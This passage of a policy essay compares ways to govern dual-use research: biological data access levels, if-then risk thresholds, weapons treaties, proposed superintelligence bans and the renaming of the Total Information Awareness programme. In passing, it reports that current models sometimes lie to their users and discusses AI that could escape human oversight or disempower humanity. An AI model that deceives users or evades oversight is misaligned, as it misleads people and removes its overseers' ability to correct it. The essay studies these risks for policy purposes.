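The simplest proposal is to widen the existing rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short brief for legislators, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks Congress to extend federal dual-use oversight to computational research and to the private sector. The center also wants standards for testing models and a process for deciding which sensitive US datasets should be available only to approved users.

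The center would limit these controls to capabilities that could help somebody create a pathogen "capable of causing a global mass-casualty event". That would exempt most biological software, including most of what the molecule-design company sells. But the center does not explain how a committee should recognise such a capability in a model. This is difficult because a model's developer may only learn what the model can do by testing it, whereas a virologist can describe the intended result of an experiment.

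Grinbaum and Adomaitis go further and apply the DURC categories to language models in general. They look for a digital version of each of the seven effects that a US advisory board drew up for biology in 2007, which are nearly the same as the seven outcomes above. In their scheme, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing the tools that detect fake content, and making an agent easier to spread becomes disguising malicious computer code. A wider host range becomes a wider range of people who can afford to misuse the technology, and a more susceptible population becomes a society that has come to rely on AI-generated text.

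Some of these comparisons are useful. Easy copying changes who can cause harm, much as a wider host range does. Others are so loose that almost any improvement in a language model would qualify, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that all research on powerful generative AI should count as DURC. That defeats much of the purpose of a category meant to single out a few worrying projects, because a committee that had to review every language model would soon approve them routinely.

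Grinbaum and Adomaitis's ideas about responsibility are more useful for following a capability after research ends. They would divide responsibility among everyone who contributes to a harmful result: the programmers who design the model, the people who choose its training data, the manufacturer, any firm that builds a service on top of it, and the user. Researchers would not be liable for everything their system might do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would also have developers test models for deliberate abuse, bring in independent testers to look for accidental harm, and publish the results alongside the model.

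They acknowledge that the threat of losing a grant has little force, because private companies pay for most large language models. They also warn about bureaucracy, recalling that earlier biosecurity guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that few scientists could apply in practice. Without a new law, their framework would largely depend on companies volunteering. They accept this, but argue that treating language models as DURC would still have symbolic and political value.

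### Controls on hazardous training data

Another way to keep controls on a capability is to restrict the inputs used to build it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the small share of new biological data that could enable a model to design dangerous viruses.

The proposal is based on experiments with two models. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2 works with whole genomes, and its developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. It then performed poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans.

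Some of the same researchers then reversed the process by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses it had not seen, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that can escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore weakens a model, but anyone with the model and the missing data can undo much of the effect. Filtering protects the public only while the data is hard to get, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to it.

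They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Host range, stability and similar traits in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on who the user is |
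| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system in which they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use this arrangement for patient records. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment's operators would block the export of the raw weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They could also require safety tests before a model left the system and require developers to agree to safeguards for its later use.

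These conditions carry control from the research to the deployed product. In the molecule-design example, the university would accept them to get the data. It could not then give the spin-out company an unrestricted copy of the model, because it would never have had one. Nobody would have to decide whether the company was doing research or selling a product.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an expert Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The board would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, which would avoid the problem US officials faced with the COVID-19 virus and the select agent list.

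The proposal covers only newly created data, not the large collections of viral sequences already online. It also assumes that the most dangerous capabilities require laboratory measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can work out what a virus does from public sequences, the controls on levels 3 and 4 will protect much less than they appear to. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because data is easy to send abroad.

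### Thresholds that trigger action

Committees and data levels both require somebody to predict which capabilities will prove dangerous. The alternative is to agree on the response now and apply it if the capability appears. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), published by RAND in December, proposes an "if-then" framework of this kind. It sets risk thresholds for hazardous capabilities in biological AI tools and matches those capabilities to policy responses, including steps officials can take beforehand. Lee et al. argue that nothing now ties safeguards to specific advances in the technology, and that existing rules cannot respond in near real time.

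Frameworks that link concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance have had support for some time. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the US National Academies preferred this approach to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in a series of workshops also strongly favoured it. Raj Panjabi (2026) makes a similar case to the public in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calling for clear triggers for action in addition to voluntary safeguards.

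There may still be time to agree on these controls. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes another RAND report's lead author as saying that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds. That RAND report, from August, recommends nine measures, including protection for some of the tools and datasets now driving medical advances.

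An if-then rule suits a carry-through system because a threshold can apply to the tool itself, wherever it is. A university model and a commercial one that cross the same threshold would face the same response. But someone has to run the test, and a company that keeps a model for internal use may have no duty to give outside testers access. Open models would have to be tested before release, because no agency can take back the copies once a developer has published the weights.

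In their August 2026 report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center treat carry-through controls as one layer among several and look for gaps at each stage where someone could prevent misuse. They describe "critical gaps" in the handling of biological risks from general-purpose AI models and make recommendations on biological data. An appendix considers who should be liable for the biological risks of AI models. The rest of the report covers detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering. That breadth is sensible because every prevention measure described here can be bypassed.

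### Two precedents: weapons reviews and model deletion

Since 1977, armed forces have worked with a rule that follows technology from the first study to its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, at each stage of the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises governments to start as early as possible and to review a weapon again if they modify it. A state cannot postpone the review by calling a weapon a research project, because the duty also applies to study.

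The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them.

Article 36 shows that lawmakers can write a duty that runs from research to deployment. It is less useful as a guide to what reviewers should ask. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and the states that negotiated the protocol agreed that nobody had to foresee every possible misuse, which is the main concern with dual-use technology. The same government also usually controls a weapon from the study to the battlefield, so there is no handover at which the duty could lapse. Governments conduct the reviews themselves, rarely publish the results, and in many cases have no standing procedure.

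The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has applied a different kind of rule that follows the work. In 2021 it settled a case alleging that Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology, which it offered to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms developed with them. The FTC has since obtained similar orders against other companies, including the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

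The FTC did not have to show that Everalbum's software was dangerous. The fault lay in how the company got the data, and it extended to everything the company built from that data, whether it called the result research or a product. If Congress made it illegal to train a model on level 4 pathogen data without permission, a regulator could use the same remedy.

But a deletion order comes after the model exists, and perhaps after people have used it, and it can't reach copies on other people's computers. It also depends on an earlier breach of the law, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained on lawful, public data. Most of the orders came from settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the power extends.

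### Can committees built for experiments judge products?

The main objection to carrying research controls forward is that the people who run them would lack the expertise to assess deployed systems. A biosafety committee knows how to assess a proposed experiment with a known virus in a particular room, but a commercial AI system may have millions of users and behave differently when somebody connects it to other software. It may also change every few weeks, so a 90-day review would often be out of date before it finished.

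Supporters of stronger controls supply some of the best evidence for this. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize US rules for requiring people without the right expertise to apply vague standards. The committees that protect human subjects regularly have to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their members' fields, and dual-use rules require scientists to judge what they can "reasonably anticipate". If committees struggle to assess research, they are unlikely to do better with products.

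The July 2026 policy has the same weakness. It requires the members of an institution's committee to have expertise in the life sciences, but it doesn't require any of them to understand software. The national board must cover more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not one of them, although the board can add other areas. With only the required expertise, the board would be poorly equipped to judge the molecule-design model.

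The usual reply is that the duty should still apply when research becomes a deployed product, though a different body can review it. Drug regulation already works this way. An ethics committee approves a clinical trial, and a separate agency decides whether the medicine can go on sale. Bloomfield and colleagues would put experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics on their Pathogen Data Board, and give local committees objective criteria such as the virus family and the amount of data. A committee that only assigns datasets to levels does not need to predict how customers will use a product.

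Others are trying to give existing reviewers better methods. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts institutions' review process for dual-use research to biological AI, in three phases: identify the concern, weigh risks against benefits, then decide and keep reviewing. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* includes plans for a calculator that developers would use to estimate risk from a model's characteristics and their deployment choices. That would at least make them think about release while they were still building the tool. But developers would supply the answers themselves and the safeguards are voluntary, so the calculator would do little to stop anyone who wanted to hide a hazard.

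The reply answers the claim that research committees would have to judge products, since a well-designed law would not require them to. But product reviewers would not know about the research committee's concerns unless the law also required someone to pass them on. The July policy requires institutions to keep compliance records and report to their funders. It does not require anyone to give those records to the company that takes over the work or to the agency that regulates the company's products.

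## The case for banning an outcome whatever the work is called

Controls that follow a technology out of the laboratory can fail at each handover. A ban on the outcome itself avoids this problem because it applies wherever the work is done. If the law forbids building nerve-gas weapons, or an AI system that could overpower a government, then building one is the same offence in a university, a company or an army, whether the project is called research, product development or maintenance.

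Legislators who want such a ban must define the outcome, either by its purpose or by what the technology can do. The decades-old treaties on chemical and biological weapons define what they prohibit by its purpose. Recent proposals to ban artificial superintelligence mostly define it by what it can do, and none of them is law. US biology policy also defines outcomes, but it mostly withholds money instead of forbidding the work.

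### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars its members from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons by their purpose rather than by a list. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

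The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine shows why the drafters avoided a closed list. Water companies hold it by the tonne and it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian government helicopters dropped it on towns. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was also a chemical weapon under the treaty, although members did not add Novichoks to the lists until the following year.

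The treaty's wording on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory manager can claim a medical purpose for ricin, a poison from castor beans that cancer researchers have studied, but no cancer laboratory needs a drum of it. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine where inspectors look and how closely. A chemical that isn't listed gets less scrutiny but can still fall under the ban.

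Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies the same criterion to germs and toxins, and also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. It covers development, production, stockpiling and acquisition but does not name research. A scientist can therefore study what makes a pathogen deadly without breaking the treaty, and the treaty does not define when that study becomes development.

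This omission led to a dispute in 2001, when the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. US officials called the project defensive research. Critics thought Article I forbade building a delivery device. The general purpose criterion could not settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about the project's purpose.

### Room for research under a chemical ban

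The chemical treaty regulates research much more precisely. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Members may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the amount they make determines how much oversight applies.

| Where | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 1 tonne at any time | Annual declarations |
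| One "single small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne, in reaction vessels of limited size | Declaration and international inspection |
| One other site for protective work | 10 kg a year | Declaration and international inspection |
| Other sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and international inspection |
| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year each | No international declaration or inspection |

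Under this arrangement, a chemist who describes the work as research gets an allowance rather than an exemption. Exceeding the allowance breaks the treaty, even if the research is sincere. The limits are meant to stop armies from building stockpiles. They do less to prevent murder, since 100 grams of a nerve agent could in principle kill thousands of people.

Protective work, such as testing gas masks, doesn't qualify for the 100-gram allowance. This exclusion is sensible because a defence laboratory is the easiest place to hide a weapons programme, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to call its work medical. Relabelling the work would bring little benefit, because anyone who wanted a militarily useful amount would soon pass the limit for medical work too.

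The biological treaty has no such thresholds, and its drafters could not easily have adopted them. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory that holds a harmless quantity today can hold a dangerous one next week. The difficulty is worse for software, because a single model can be copied a million times.

### The dispute over chemicals for law enforcement

The general purpose criterion depends heavily on its list of permitted purposes, and "law enforcement" proved to be the weak one. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, before storming it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. British government scientists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two drugs related to fentanyl, in samples from survivors.

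If soldiers had used the Moscow theatre aerosol in battle, they would have been using a chemical weapon. Russia treated its use in the theatre as law enforcement, and could cite the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention in support. The treaty permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which implies that police may use some chemicals other than tear gas. The negotiators also had not meant to outlaw lethal injection, which some countries use to execute prisoners.

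Opponents answered that tear gas is a special case because the treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Drugs that act on the central nervous system can stop people breathing, and nobody can control the dose each person inhales in a crowded room. They also feared that states could develop, test and stockpile these drugs under the label of law enforcement, which the treaty permits, and later hand them to the army.

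Australia and other countries campaigned for years to close the gap. On 1 December 2021, the treaty's members decided that aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against.

The decision mentions only use, but it probably also covers development and storage. Once spraying these drugs is no longer a permitted purpose, a state that develops or stores them for spraying has no exception to rely on, and Article II makes them chemical weapons. But the decision came 19 years after the siege, and it does not cover darts, injections or ordinary riot control agents. It interprets the treaty without amending it, so the ten states that voted no may deny that it binds them.

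### From weapons to superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially better than people at all or nearly all mental work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to learn how to control such a system before they build one. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

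Some politicians regard the weapons treaties as a model. In a House of Lords debate in January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker cited the Chemical Weapons Convention in support of a moratorium and pointed out that over 98% of countries had ratified such agreements. The debate also touched on Britain's Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Both precedents were easier to put into rules than a ban on superintelligence would be, because days and quantities of sarin can be measured and there is no agreed unit for superintelligence.

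Three proposals have been drafted in detail. ControlAI, a British campaign group, prepared a bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The text is in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same definition when describing the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced.

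In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives its main terms. MIRI has published the agreement by Scher and colleagues, as well as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

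| | ControlAI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage UK security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
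| Research | No research defence to intentional development; separate offence of automating AI research | No separate research rule in the sponsors' summary | Control or ban on five kinds of research |
| Development | Crime if intentional or reckless | Ban, plus a pause on other advanced AI | Ban, plus limits on all large training runs |
| Deployment | Crime to deploy or operate | Ban; federal approval for other advanced AI | Ban |
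| Precursors | Computing power, four skills and automated AI research | Ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Limits on chips, training and research methods |

### How the proposals would treat a product update

Under ControlAI's draft, a company that made its AI assistant better at breaking into computer networks could not protect itself by calling the change a routine update. Hacking is one of four "precursor skills", along with manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve an AI's ability in any of them counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. For this intentional offence, the draft rules out the defences that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes" or that the company hoped to do good.

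If the improvement in the dangerous skill was a side effect, prosecutors could allege recklessness. The court would presume from the improvement that there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. This would be easier if the company had skipped government-required precautions, such as filtering its training data and not rewarding the skill during training.

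The draft counts a skill only if the system can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. It would cover an agent that breaks into networks on its own, but probably not a tool that helps a security tester find weaknesses.

Sanders and Casar would first impose a general pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The precursor characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. An update that gave a chatbot one of these abilities would be illegal whatever the developer called it.

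Final approval depends on public deployment, so it would not automatically cover a system that the developer used only internally. Officials would have to learn of such a system from the earlier plan. Stan reports that companies building advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, which would give officials another way to control them. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with their first announcement, Sanders and Casar also proposed penalties for anyone who tried to "circumvent" the bans. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

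MIRI's treaty begins with the broadest wording of the three. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article I* forbids its members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to seek to, "by any means". The later articles depend much less on intentions, because they count computing operations:

- Up to 10^22 operations, a training run needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance to a new international agency, which can watch it, refuse it or pause it.
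- Above 10^24, the treaty bans the run.
- For "post-training", meaning further training of an existing model, the ban begins at 10^23.

The drafters anticipated that companies would call new development an update, so any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. A company could still try to split a large update into pieces, since the limits apply to each run. But it would need more than ten runs to pass 10^23 without reporting any of them, all on chips that inspectors were monitoring.

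Each text would treat the molecule-design model differently. ControlAI's draft would probably not apply while a human customer chose the designs, but might apply once an AI agent ran the model unaided. Sanders and Casar's bill could apply earlier, if the model helped people design biological weapons. Under the treaty, only the model's training matters. ESM3's developers reported using slightly more than 10^24 operations to train that protein model, so the treaty would prohibit training a similar one, although ESM3 is plainly not a superintelligence. The agency could grant an exception for medical technology, but only if two-thirds of its Executive Council agreed.

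### Where the two bills stand

Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets backbench MPs make a short case for a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the bill's second reading, the first full debate, was set for 13 November. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, had asked the prime minister to support it.

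The government declined to back the ban, and ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law without government support. Sobel has presented the bill mainly as a way to "compel the government to reckon with" the threat.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

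### Proving a forbidden purpose

Few people write down that they are building a forbidden weapon. The Soviet programme could point to its pharmaceutical work, and a company that wanted to build superintelligence could truthfully say that it was improving a product. A ban that depends on purpose may therefore punish only people who admit a prohibited purpose or carelessly reveal it.

The drafters respond by inferring the purpose from the work. Under MIRI's treaty, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". ControlAI's draft presumes only a substantial risk and leaves prosecutors to prove the rest. It would also set up a self-reporting scheme for developers who took the required precautions but got a dangerous result by accident, so that fear of prosecution would not stop them from disclosing it.

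These presumptions would make enforcement much easier, but they change what the law bans. An inspector who cannot recognise superintelligence will enforce the training limit, and developers can work just below it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data quickly make models more capable at any given scale of training. In a few years, a model trained with 10^24 operations could be far stronger than one trained with the same number today.

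The treaty therefore also restricts five categories of research: better methods for creating advanced models, training methods that work on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful chip designs. The agency would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not allow anyone to teach or publish banned research, a rule that would conflict with free-speech law in some countries.

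At this point the ban depends on a list of prohibited subjects as well as on the outcome, and the agency's Research Controls division would have to decide whether a new paper fell within one of those subjects. The chemical treaty also combines a broad criterion with lists, but its lists are mainly used to direct inspectors. Under MIRI's rules, a scientist could commit a violation by making a modest improvement to a training algorithm.

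### Definitions that catch too little or too much

Critics can fairly ask what these laws would ban. In a written answer in November 2025, the British minister Baroness Lloyd referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but accepted that the possibility was serious (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The campaigners' own definitions have also varied. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another proposal the group supports, which defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". A system could meet the definition in ControlAI's bill without threatening international stability.

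*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announced the plan in early September. The sponsors' summary then covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which the best current models arguably do already. Within weeks, Sanders and Casar changed the wording, and the bill they introduced applies to systems that beat people in most domains or tasks. This is a clear improvement, although whether a system qualifies still depends on which tasks are counted.

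A definition based on catastrophic capability avoids that problem but is almost impossible to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to destroy humanity. In practice, the ban would depend mostly on the precursors, and existing systems already show some of them. One of Sanders and Casar's precursor characteristics is the capacity to deceive people, and Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. Read literally, that criterion could ban ordinary chatbots.

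ControlAI's draft has a similar difficulty. An AI agent that made enough money to rent its own computers would have one of the four precursor skills, and many companies would like to sell an agent that earns money. The draft requires that greater proficiency be a reasonable sign of approaching superintelligence, so courts could exclude trivial cases. But a developer facing a possible life sentence might not know until the trial whether a court would exclude their agent.

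Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that medical breakthroughs could continue. MIRI's researchers say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they prefer to set it low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would let people keep using models like these but ban new training on that scale.

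This position is coherent for anyone who accepts their estimate of the danger, but it involves conceding that the treaty would prohibit many harmless systems to prevent a few catastrophic ones. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller will find that too restrictive, and better drafting won't resolve the disagreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the danger but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

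### Checking that everyone has stopped

The biological treaty shows how a broad ban can fail when its members have to trust one another. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate and lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspected site, yet no member requested one in its first 25 years. MIRI's researchers believe that a single violation of a superintelligence ban could be fatal, so such a ban would need stronger checks than either treaty has.

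ControlAI's draft provides for quite intrusive checks. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch or record the test. Large suppliers of computing power would have to register their customers, the amount each one used and the purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". A customer could easily lie about the purpose, since the supplier will generally know only what the customer chooses to disclose. The amount used is much harder to disguise, and inspectors could use it to find the right building.

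The draft's geographical reach is a bigger problem. Activity carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom would not by itself be an offence. A company that managed a foreign project from London could be liable, but one that moved the whole project abroad would not be. ControlAI responds that the British law is a first step, and the draft would oblige the government to seek an international ban. Sanders and Casar would also direct the United States to pursue one.

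Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their proposed agreement would therefore start with the United States and China and expand from there. It relies on chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could measure a facility's power use and rerun its declared computations to see whether the results matched. A country suspected of a violation would have to open a site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection.

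Research would be harder to check, since an algorithm can be worked out on a whiteboard. The treaty suggests interviewing AI researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Its notes cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for an advanced model. A group that small would be easy to watch, though a secret project might use researchers who fall short of Luan's standard. Watching people would also become less useful as AI systems did more of the research.

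MIRI's researchers acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the powers involved could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will does not yet exist. Their proposed treaty would allow members to sabotage or destroy computing facilities if other measures fail, including those of countries that never joined. Inspectors would not have to trust a government's description of its work, but a mistaken inference about a data centre could start a war.

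## Does prohibited work come back under another name?

The three positions disagree first about how often relabelling happens. If it is rare, or only delays when a product must comply with product law, legislators can leave research alone with little harm. If it is common, they have good reason to make duties follow the work or to ban the outcome. Much of the argument so far comes from people who have found loopholes by reading the rules closely, but that doesn't show that anyone has used them.

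The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear case of relabelling, and critics would add Japan's research whaling and the drugs that Russia sprayed in the name of law enforcement. The best-known cases from US research policy and AI are less clear.

### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, set up an office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. Its central project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), aimed to spot terrorists by searching huge numbers of ordinary records, such as visa applications, car rentals and airline tickets, for patterns that might precede an attack. DARPA presented this as research. According to *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (Seifert, 2006), the agency said it would build experimental prototypes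 using legally available data and leave any real use to other agencies.

DARPA changed the programme's name from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003, but this did not reassure Congress. Legislators clearly had further renaming in mind when they cut off the money that September. According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), section 8131 barred spending on the programme under either name, on "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, and on the individual components that DARPA had developed.

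The same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which legislators described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. These conditions did not limit further development.

Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reported the exception at the time, along with a comment from Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA. Wyden took the wording to mean that the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans at home. But a Senate aide quoted in Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* could not disclose which projects had moved, how much money went with them or which agencies received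 them.

National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported, citing documents and unnamed intelligence sources, that two of the most important parts of Total Information Awareness (TIA) had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity. This office at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters built technology mainly for the agency.

| | Prototype system | Genoa II |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tying together TIA's tools for extracting, analysing and sharing information | Helping analysts and policy staff anticipate and prevent attacks |
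| New name | Basketball | Topsail |
| Evidence that the work was the same | A Defense Department document describes Basketball in the exact words of the 2002 TIA contract | A 2005 contract announcement repeats the old description almost word for word |
| Last known position | Funded until at least September 2004 | Facing cancellation for lack of money in February 2006 |

The contractor's emails also suggest that the work continued under another name. Brian Sharkey, an executive at Hicks & Associates who had helped Poindexter sell the original idea to the Pentagon, told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that much of their previous work could continue. A colleague reminded staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

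This is good evidence, although it comes mostly from one reporter. *TIA Reboots* (2006) quotes a separate Newsweek report in which two officials said that the core of TIA survived as Topsail. National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) gives the same account but cites National Journal for the move, so it is not independent confirmation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything. When Wyden asked intelligence chiefs at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else", two said they didn't know. The third, former NSA director Michael Hayden, asked to answer in closed session, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*.

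The work continued under new names, but it is harder to tell whether anyone broke the law. Section 8131 covered successor programmes whatever their names, so calling the prototype "Basketball" could not have made it legal. The two projects were lawful only if they fitted the exception for foreign intelligence, and nobody can judge that without having read the classified annex. The new names mainly kept the public, and apparently some legislators, from recognising the projects.

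The permitted use may also have changed. TIA's critics feared that the government would search Americans' records, and the exception ruled out deploying the tools that way. National Journal's documents do not show that the NSA used the tools in its domestic eavesdropping. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the NSA had not done so as part of Popp's research, but he could not speak for what it did separately. If officials respected the limits, Congress stopped the use it most objected to and let the research go on, roughly as supporters of the product-first position would want.

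The National Research Council was much gloomier, concluding that Congress had driven the work out of public sight, freed it from earlier statutory restrictions and weakened the debate about its proper limits. The point about restrictions seems overstated, since section 8131 set limits of its own. The council also found that the loss of funding had unintentionally stopped DARPA-funded work on a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between an analyst and a private database and release only what the analyst had authority to see. Work on the search tools continued.

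### Exemptions for vaccines and surveillance

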